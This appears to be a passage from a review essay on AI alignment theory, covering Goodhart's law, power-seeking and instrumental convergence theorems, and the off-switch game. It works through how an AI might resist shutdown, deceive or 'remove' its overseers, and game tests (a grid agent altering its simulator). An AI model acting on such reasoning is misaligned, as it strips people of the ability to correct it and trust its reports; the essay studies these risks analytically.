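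Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the real value, the real value instead rises without limit as the developers relax the penalty. For example, if value and error follow the same bell curve independently, an answer that scores 6 has a real value of 3 on average, and one that scores 10 has a real value of 5. The score overstates the real value, as in the employer's case, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find only a very weak form of the law when the errors follow a bell curve. They find a strong form when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, in which case the highest-scoring options get worse as their scores rise.

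This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which real value follows a bell curve and the reward model makes large errors, but only on answers of middling quality. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero, yet the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones that the reward model has grossly overrated, because excellent answers are rarer than large errors about mediocre ones.

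To see which kind of tail real reward models have, the researchers tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. Most plots of the scores looked like a bell curve, and one was ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for texts that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, a tiny gain for a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about two small models from 2023 or 2024, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and other rewards may well have heavy tails. A trading agent's profits do, and capping the reward would leave the agent indifferent between a large loss and a ruinous one.

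Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and others found that real quality eventually falls when training optimises too strongly for a small reward model's score. Light tails and independence together would rule that out, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails in practice. They also conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

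*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the favourable conditions are so narrow that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. Developers do lack a guarantee of success, as the paper says, but that is not evidence that they will fail, and the existing measurements point towards light tails. The more worrying question is whether the errors are independent of real value, which counting extreme scores cannot answer.

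### How much a safe goal has to contain

Each result so far concerns a particular kind of flaw. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to cover all of them by asking how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain to be safe. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. A reward for curing a disease is consequentialist, whereas a reward for copying what a doctor does is not, because it scores the actions themselves. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because they leave the system free to succeed in ways nobody has thought of, but that freedom also makes them risky.

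Marklund and colleagues' running example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits and outages become rarer. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Both measures look excellent, but the grid is heading for a major blackout. As with the outcome pump, forbidding this trick would leave others open, and they argue that there are too many to list in advance.

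Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The first, the *contemporary value*, is the best that a policy can achieve when it is chosen with no knowledge of either the environment or the designers' preferences. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. For the grid, this is the value of carrying on under human management. The second, the *primordial value*, is the best that can be achieved when a fully capable agent maximises an objective chosen with no knowledge of the preferences. Such an agent very competently rearranges the world towards an arbitrary end. Marklund and colleagues assume that the result would usually be close to worthless for people, far worse than the fallen robot. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines. How bad a catastrophe has to be therefore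 depends on the chosen threshold, and one set just under the contemporary value would include even a slight loss.

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information I, in bits, that a proxy must carry about the true preferences if an agent that maximises it perfectly is to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ D / p, where D = T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B)).

T is the safety threshold, and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The quantity p is what the paper calls the attainability of an outcome, taken for the most attainable one. Attainability is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring the outcome about would succeed, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in.

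With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term B of 0.01, D = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.3 bits. The minimum is much larger because D is divided by attainability. If the most attainable outcome has one chance in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. People who convey their preferences by choosing between two options supply at most one bit per choice, so they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is laborious but possible. At one chance in a trillion, the minimum is 2.3 trillion bits, or about 290 gigabytes, all of it information about what people want.

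Attainability matters because naming a good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. If each good outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designers need to list about a million before they can expect one to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues think the actual numbers are enormous. In the grid example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe, perhaps terabytes long, and very few such records will be attainable. A full contingency plan would need millions or billions of these records.

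The theorem also assumes that each outcome's value is independent of the others, so learning one value gives no information about the rest. Someone who told the agent that a blackout in March was bad would have to tell it separately that one in April was bad. People's values don't work this way, as the paper acknowledges. It offers a second theorem in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and each group's value is independent of the others. The formula is unchanged except that p is now the attainability of a whole group.

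The result depends on how easy it is to reach a group of outcomes that the company values equally. If one group is "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt", and a capable system could reach some outcome in that group nine times out of ten, the minimum drops to 2.6 bits. Marklund and colleagues reply that grouping may not help. If each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and the outcomes in a group are always either all attainable or all unattainable, then a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. But the second assumption is hard to accept. Two futures of the grid may differ only in whether a certain customer telephones at 14:03 or at 14:04. The company values them equally, but only one is attainable in any given environment, because the customer calls at one time or the other. A group that contains all such variations could therefore be reachable in almost every environment,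 even though each member is reachable in almost none.

Even if the minimum were low, a safe goal might still be hard to write, though this theorem would no longer show that it is. The remaining disagreement would be empirical. It would be about how well a system that has learned what people think of some outcomes can judge the strange ones that only a very capable optimiser would reach. The worst case for the designers is a system that judges ordinary outcomes well but is unreliable on these strange ones.

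Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They add a penalty that keeps the agent close to the harmless policies from the first baseline, and a parameter that sets how hard it optimises. If some of the harmless policies are better than others, then for any positive amount of information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a parameter setting at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. So pursuing a crude goal can be better than doing nothing if the system is limited, but may be ruinous if the system is extremely capable. The company's budget showed the same pattern, rising to (4, 4, 4) before it fell.

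The theorem proves that a good setting exists but doesn't show how to find it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. In the budget example, the company would have had to stop when the proxy reached 2.77 out of a possible 3.58, and nothing in the proxy marks that point. The company could have found the point by watching the crews, but only if it already knew that the proxy left them out.

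All of these models assume an optimiser that pushes the proxy as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot reaches the maximum of its objective by definition, and the agent in Marklund and colleagues' theorem knows its environment completely. Real systems usually stop training early and then run with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system is not explicitly maximising any consequentialist objective once it is in use, but leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

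## Why different goals make the same means useful

An electricity company's grid system and a machine that makes paperclips have very different goals, but both would achieve more with more money, computing power and years of operation. The argument's third premise generalises from such cases. If resources, power and continued operation help with most goals, we can predict some of what would help a system without knowing its goal.

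### The theses of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro (2008) called these general-purpose subgoals the "basic AI drives". *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) explains several of them using the example of a system that always takes whichever action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. If it predicts that fewer paperclips would be made without it, it has a reason to stay in working order. If it predicts that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, it has a reason to keep its current goal. More resources, including computing power, would let it make more paperclips.

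Bostrom put the point more generally in 2012. He called a means convergent if having it would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the means that Omohundro, Bostrom and others have proposed, including self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and keeping one's options open. Tarsney thinks that many of these, and perhaps all, are forms of power, by which he means the ability to influence what happens. An agent loses that ability if it dies, and has more of it when it has more resources or information.

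Neither thesis predicts exactly what a system would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger program. You can't foresee its next move, but you can be fairly sure it will win.

Bostrom also warned against being reassured by an AI's good behaviour. In his example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi may serve people well for as long as that yields the most digits. But if it ever expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn" (Bostrom, quoted in Sharadin, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*).

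### Three claims in one thesis

Bostrom's thesis starts with what would help and ends with what agents will do. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these and adds a stronger claim that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- *Usefulness*: some things would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
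- *Catastrophic pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad uses money to show that an agent may not pursue something at any cost just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. World domination doesn't appeal to him at all. An agent with several goals may refuse to advance one of them at the expense of the rest, however useful the means.

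One informal argument for catastrophic pursuit is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want, and that these systems will seek power to a disastrous degree. Thorstad accepts that some difference is likely, but notes that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or that values something else highly enough to outweigh that concern.

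He doubts that language models are like that. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. So it could supply the moral considerations that the goal had left out, but a chat reply is weak evidence of how a system would act.

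Because informal arguments of this kind have left critics unconvinced, several researchers have tried to prove results about power mathematically.

### Taking resources from places the goal ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine a universe made of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Some actions use up resources, some produce them, and some are available only if the agent has enough resources. The agent has a separate utility function for each region and chooses the strategy that maximises the sum of these utilities at the end. It is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gives it the same utility.

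Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region and eventually recover whatever it spends doing so, as when solar panels return more energy than it took to build them. If the extraction is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, at least one best strategy includes it. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every best strategy includes the extraction. This can hold even if the agent cares a little about the region. If the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ to the agent, every best strategy still includes the extraction whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ.

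Their toy universe shows the mechanism. Each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it for good and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to flip a bit. Suppose people have arranged the region they live in as 0110, and a second region is 0000. The agent scores one point for every 1 in the second region and nothing for the human region. If it leaves the human region alone, it has to burn two bits in the second region to flip the remaining two, for a score of 2. If it burns all four human bits, it can flip all four bits in the second region and score 4.

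If each 1 in the human region now scores two points, the agent no longer burns anything there. It reaches its best total, 9, by burning three bits of the other region, flipping the fourth, and changing the human region to 1111, which overwrites people's own arrangement of that region.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as trade yields more than force, whereas Mark Waser had argued that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too. The agent would strip the Earth even with abundant energy available in space, unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that exception implausible, since each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. Frank Tipler had argued instead that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

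Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the result for indifferent agents is unsurprising. He compares such agents to himself grinding coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. The thesis was supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people. The result involving Δ does cover them, but it implies only that they will sometimes move resources, as most decision-makers sometimes should. To cause a catastrophe, they would need an opportunity to take enough resources to disempower humanity, and would have to judge it worthwhile. Thorstad finds no argument that this is likely. He adds that designers set the weight on the human region and could make it large. They could also cap the agent's utility, or multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it morally non-catastrophic.

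In the toy universe, raising the value of each 1 in the human region from zero to two points saved the region from burning, but the agent still erased the pattern 0110 because it was counting 1s. This suggests that a large weight protects people only if the agent's utility for their region matches what they want for it, which is again the problem of underspecified goals. The theorems don't show how often designers will fail to specify such a utility. They also assume an agent that can find its best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude only that a weaker system would probably do the same if it could work out how.

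### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues consider options instead of resources in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, an agent might choose between two branches. One leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a choice among three end states, where the agent then stays. To represent complete ignorance of the agent's goal, we draw a reward for each of the four end states, including shutdown, independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies on the second branch three times in four. With n end states on that branch, the probability is n/(n + 1), or 99% when n is 99.

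The argument doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Take any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them. Turner and colleagues count in roughly this way. When they say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many reshufflings favour the first option as favour the second.

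As Thorstad's 2026 paper sets out, they define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in, and V*(s) is the total reward it collects from there onwards if it acts optimally. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. If the rewards in the small case are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The start of the second branch has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

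Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, one state has at least as much power as another if it offers at least as many options. It does so if, after some relabelling of states, every future available from the second state is also available from the first. They also prove that, if the agent has no other way to reach either set of futures, moving towards the larger set is optimal at least as often as moving towards the smaller one. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give distant rewards nearly full weight will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

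Real systems are rarely optimal, and two later papers try to avoid assuming that they are. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) require only that a decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that changing a parameter such as the reward changes which outcomes it selects. In the small case, an agent might compare two of the four end states, chosen at random, and take the better one. By symmetry, it still ends up on the second branch three times in four. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider trained agents, for which many goals can fit the training rewards equally well, as with the agent that learned to reach either doors or red things. They assume that the agent has acquired one of these goals and show, under simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation.

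### What the count of goals leaves out

Thorstad's 2026 paper makes three objections to the step from these theorems to catastrophe. One is that Turner and colleagues' result is about avoiding shutdown, which matters mainly at a later stage of the argument. The result helps explain why people could not switch off a system that was already seizing control, but not why the system would try to seize control in the first place. Another is that "power" in their sense means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent whose goal is to save the whales would have reason to seek it.

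An agent that avoids shutdown may have to act against the people who want to shut it down. How far it would go depends on what else it values, and the theorems don't determine that.

Thorstad also argues that counting reshuffled goals predicts very little about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A reshuffling that swaps these values produces someone he could not easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes most reshufflings criminal without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, a shutdown-seeking agent need not be a lucky exception if its designers have trained it reasonably well. In the small case, suppose training has set the reward for shutdown at 0.9, while the other three rewards are still random between 0 and 1. All three fall below 0.9 in 0.9³ = 73% of cases, so the agent now usually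 prefers shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this objection by counting only the goals that training has left possible. Their result still assumes that training doesn't favour the harmless goals among these. Tarsney makes a more modest argument from counting goals. If intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goal, and developers can't be sure before deployment that they have instilled the right one, then the fact that most possible goals share a tendency is a reason not to be extremely confident that a new system lacks it.

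In the last objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this works, and designers have an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent will notice that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same. In the second case, counting states was also a poor guide to how agents regard shutdown.

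In the small case, the result depends heavily on whether each state's value is drawn independently. With 97 dream states in place of shutdown and three end states on the other branch, dreaming is best in 97% of independent draws. If the agent values all 97 dream states equally, they share a single draw, and dreaming is best only 25% of the time.

Defenders of the theorems can accept that similar states should not count separately and rebuild the argument on that basis. The goals people give AI systems mostly concern the outside world, which can turn out in many more relevantly different ways if the system stays active than if it counts sheep. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a claim about which goals systems have, and the theorems were meant to work without one.

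### Random desires and moderate needs

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow asks what instrumental rationality would lead an agent to do if its desires were random. He finds some convergence, but less than Bostrom did. According to Thorstad's 2024 paper, Gallow's result is that such an agent tends to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek power. He also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. And an agent can prefer to keep its options open without preferring to make them as secure as possible.

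Sharadin questions what it means for resources to be useful. He argues that Bostrom's worrying conclusion holds only if *extreme* amounts of resources promote almost any goal, and that whether they do depends on what "promote" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but philosophers have had trouble saying more likely than what. The comparison can't be with doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing, because any follow-up email will annoy the committee. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, although it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

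Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Almost any goal gives an agent reason to prefer extreme resources to none, but that preference is dangerous only if the agent has no option in between. Sharadin points out that almost any goal also gives a person reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, and nobody needs to fear that person unless those are the only choices. A reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones would be much more worrying, but many goals don't give an agent that reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner store right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would do worse with extreme wealth.

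On another philosophical account of promotion, which doesn't rely on probability, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand, counting one more promotes its goal but acquiring another dollar does not, so this account supports Bostrom's conclusion even less.

Sharadin concedes that his examples are easy or humble goals, whereas Bostrom's are open-ended. An agent that calculates pi, for example, could apparently use any amount of computing power. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, and that having extreme resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, because doing so is harder than settling for a moderate amount and failing could be more devastating.

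Sharadin's case has two weaknesses. First, an agent that wants to buy gum right now has no time to do better, but Bostrom's agent with the goal of making ten paperclips could keep using resources to become surer that it had made ten. If it maximises its probability of success, it may still do slightly better with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Second, the goals that matter are those people give to machines, such as raising sales or reducing power cuts, and many of these are open-ended. We can infer little about these goals from how common open-ended goals are among all possible goals. Sharadin's point about the difficulty of pursuit is harder to answer, because it depends on how capable the system is and what it stands to lose.

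### Tarsney's account

Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper, accepts that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal. He tries to state exactly what is true in the idea.

Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, and at others the branch is random, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy therefore gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for every outcome. The agent always chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way.

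A *random agent* is one whose utilities are drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally probable utility function. It rules out no utility function, and it gives probability zero to agents that don't care which outcome occurs. These conditions are weaker than the assumptions in the small case, because the utilities don't have to be independent or uniformly distributed.

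An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways and proves, for each definition, how a random agent chooses between the two positions.

| The stronger position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More than half the time |
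| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room beyond them in every direction | With probability 1 |
| As in the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| As in the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More than half the time |

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can give any one of them a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. More money would let it raise the 60% to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. This helps whichever outcome the agent prefers, so any agent that isn't indifferent between the three gains from having more money. If its utilities for the outcomes are 1, 0.5 and 0, its expected utility rises from 0.7 to 0.85.

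Relabelling outcomes makes the definition of power more flexible but weakens the prediction. Suppose one branch gives outcomes A, B and C the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and a second lets the agent choose either (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) or (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels A and B in the first branch, it matches one of the second branch's options. The second branch also has another option, so it counts as more powerful. But an agent that prefers A to B takes the first branch and one that prefers B to A takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

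Several of the means on the traditional list fit this scheme under some simplifying assumptions. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had died, so survival only adds to its options. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore what it learns. General-purpose resources may let the agent do more towards any goal, although Tarsney finds this connection more tenuous. His treatment of survival leaves out goals that concern the shutdown itself. For example, an agent that values obeying an order to stop can't achieve this by ignoring the order and then doing nothing.

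Gallow had objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, it is useful by definition and the thesis is uninteresting. Tarsney's definition doesn't mention the agent's own ends, only what it can bring about. He also points out that his results imply something about costs. If a position is worth strictly more to an agent, the agent will run some risk to reach it. Let s be the value of the stronger position, w the value of the weaker one, and b the value of a bad outcome that occurs with probability p if the agent tries for more power. Trying is worthwhile if

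p < (s − w)/(s − b).

With the figures above and b = 0, the agent would accept a risk of up to 0.15/0.85, or about 18%.

### Why the prediction often fails

In most real choices, each option closes off some possibilities that another leaves open, and the power relations in the table often don't rank such options. Tarsney proves that no better definition can remove this problem entirely. Unless we know more about how a random agent's utilities arise, there is no complete ranking of positions that it will reliably follow.

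The proof uses two positions. If there are four outcomes, for example, the agent in the first position can eliminate one and give the other three a probability of 1/3 each. In the second position, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each.

| Agent | Value of eliminating one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
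| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we know nothing about which outcomes an agent likes, it could be either kind. To predict its choice, we need to know which kind it is, and that requires some information about the process that produced its goals. Here Tarsney comes close to Thorstad, who argues that predictions about power-seeking require assumptions about how agents learn and about the environment in which developers train them.

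Tarsney also leaves open how the results change for agents that care about their own actions as well as outcomes. Such an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it refuses even when power would help. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so seeking power may still be the more likely choice. But developers know something about the agents they build, and may be able to make the aversion much more likely.

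### When near-absolute power is available

The problem of ranking positions largely disappears for the most powerful ones. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be worth more to an agent that maximises expected utility, whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Nobody could have such power in practice, but a position close to it is worth almost as much.

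If an agent assigns a utility of 1 to its favourite outcome and 0 to failure, and expects a utility of 0.7 in its present position, it would accept a risk of failure of up to 30% to gain absolute power. If it already expects 0.95, it would accept only up to 5%. Most such agents therefore have reason to seek near-absolute power unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by trying.

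The predictive value of instrumental convergence depends partly on the world in which the agent acts. If a system has superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, we can infer a lot about what would serve it from the fact that most goals favour power. In a world more like ours, with many competing agents, even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power. Pursuing power there carries great risks and rules out some attractive outcomes, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks we may then learn relatively little from convergence.

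He leaves it to later work to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when the attempt reduces its reward. In the small case, suppose that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 0.3. The share of random goals for which staying active is still best then falls from 75% to 45%. With a reduction of 0.5, it falls to 27%. These figures describe random goals, not trained systems, but they show how much a prediction of power-seeking can depend on the reward an agent must give up to seek power. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

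One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza. They can't all have this power once they want different toppings and refuse to give way, because each can then be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

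## The instructing party as an obstacle

An AI system and the party instructing it can come into conflict when their goals differ. The party can stop the system, change its goal, and control the reward signal (the scores some systems learn from). Each of these can prevent the system from reaching the score it would otherwise get.

Suppose the electricity company's system aims only to reduce the average number of hours without power. If the company switches it off, the average stops falling. If the company rewrites the goal to protect the customers in the remote valley, the system will stop disconnecting them, which is a loss under the old goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that this gives the system a reason to resist the change even if it knows that the company intended a different goal. A system whose goal is the reward itself has the most reason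 to control the reward signal.

Carlsmith compares such a system to a nuclear accident, in which contamination spreads and is hard to remove. The difference is that a capable system with a reason to avoid correction might also work against the people trying to correct it.

### When removal scores higher than compliance

Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 1 to the system and being interrupted is worth 0. If it complies, and the party would interrupt it with probability p, its expected score is 1 − p. It could instead try to remove the party, meaning to end the party's ability to interfere, whether by harming people, locking them out or copying itself beyond their reach. If this succeeds with probability s and costs c either way, and a failed attempt ends in shutdown, the expected score is s − c. Removal therefore scores higher when

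s − c > 1 − p.

| Probability of interruption, p | Score for complying | With c = 0.05, removal scores higher if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | s is above 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | s is above 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | s is above 0.10 |

If the company would interrupt in one case out of ten, a system with an even chance of winning a struggle does far better by complying (0.90) than by fighting (0.45). Once its chance of winning passes 95%, removing the company becomes the better option, although the system's goal hasn't changed. This supports Bostrom's warning against being reassured by good behaviour. His term "treacherous turn" describes an extreme case, in which a system does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

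The last row shows an exception for weak systems. A weak system might comply when shutdown is unlikely, but when shutdown is almost certain, even a small chance of preventing it is worth taking, because the system loses little if the attempt fails.

The inequality describes a system that gives no weight to the people it removes or to their authority. If the system counts disobedience as a loss of 2, removal is never the better option. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat resistance as dependent on the system and its constraints, not on capability alone. The value of p also depends on the goal. A company has little reason to interrupt a system that is doing what the company wants, so a badly underspecified goal makes conflict more likely.

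The party may also be useful to the system. The electricity company's engineers repair lines and buy fuel, and without them the system might achieve only 80% of its goal. Removing the company would then score 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 even if it were certain to succeed, which is less than the 0.90 for complying. This would change if the system learned to do without the engineers, but not if it only got better at defeating the company. The same applies to the drone if its weapons stay locked without the operator's approval.

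Removal also has to beat whatever else the system could do about the party. With p = 0.1, for example:

- *Persuasion:* if reassuring the company costs 0.01 and reduces the chance of interruption to 0.03, the system scores 0.96. Removal can't match this even if it is certain to succeed.
- *Deception:* if the company discovers the lie one time in ten and then always shuts the system down, the same reassurance scores only about 0.86, so honest compliance is better.
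- *Waiting:* if s will rise from 0.5 to 0.99 within a year, and the company has a 2% chance of interrupting before then, waiting and then removing the company scores 0.98 × 0.94, or about 0.92.
- *Bargaining:* the system might accept a revised goal, worth 0.97 by its old one, in return for a promise of no further interference. This requires each side to trust the other.

The argument therefore supports the broad claim that a system with the wrong goal often has some reason to reduce people's control over it. It gives weaker support to the claim that the system should attack them, because attacking people is usually one of the harder and riskier ways to reduce their control. But successful deception could also leave the company unable to correct the system.

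### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system takes its goal as given. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask what happens if a robot instead wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

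Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its action being worth +1 to the human and 0.4 to its being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case they are in, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Leaving the off switch alone and waiting for the human to decide is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is 0.4 more than acting at once.

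Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision is useful because it gives the robot information about the action. If the robot instead shut down at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would do better to act at once.

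The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting is worth 0.98 and waiting is worth 0.99. At full certainty both are worth 1, and any chance that the human will wrongly press the switch makes it better to bypass them.

Human error can also remove the advantage when the robot is unsure. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability q, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth q − e and acting is worth 2q − 1. For a robot that thinks the action is probably good, waiting is better only if

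e < 1 − q.

The robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be when acting alone. With q = 0.6, it defers if the human is wrong less than 40% of the time, but with q = 0.99 the limit falls to 1%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

In their own model of error, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

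Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its real value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human's judgement is better, while the second is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and this model of error as unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

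These results are less reassuring for very capable systems, which may be more certain than their supervisors and more often right. Designers could make a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that the robot in the game can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn this, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

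An agent that is uncertain only about how to achieve its goal can still resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. But it is certain that its goal is internal satisfaction, so it would still resist when the programmers tried to stop it drugging people.

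### Designing an agent that accepts correction

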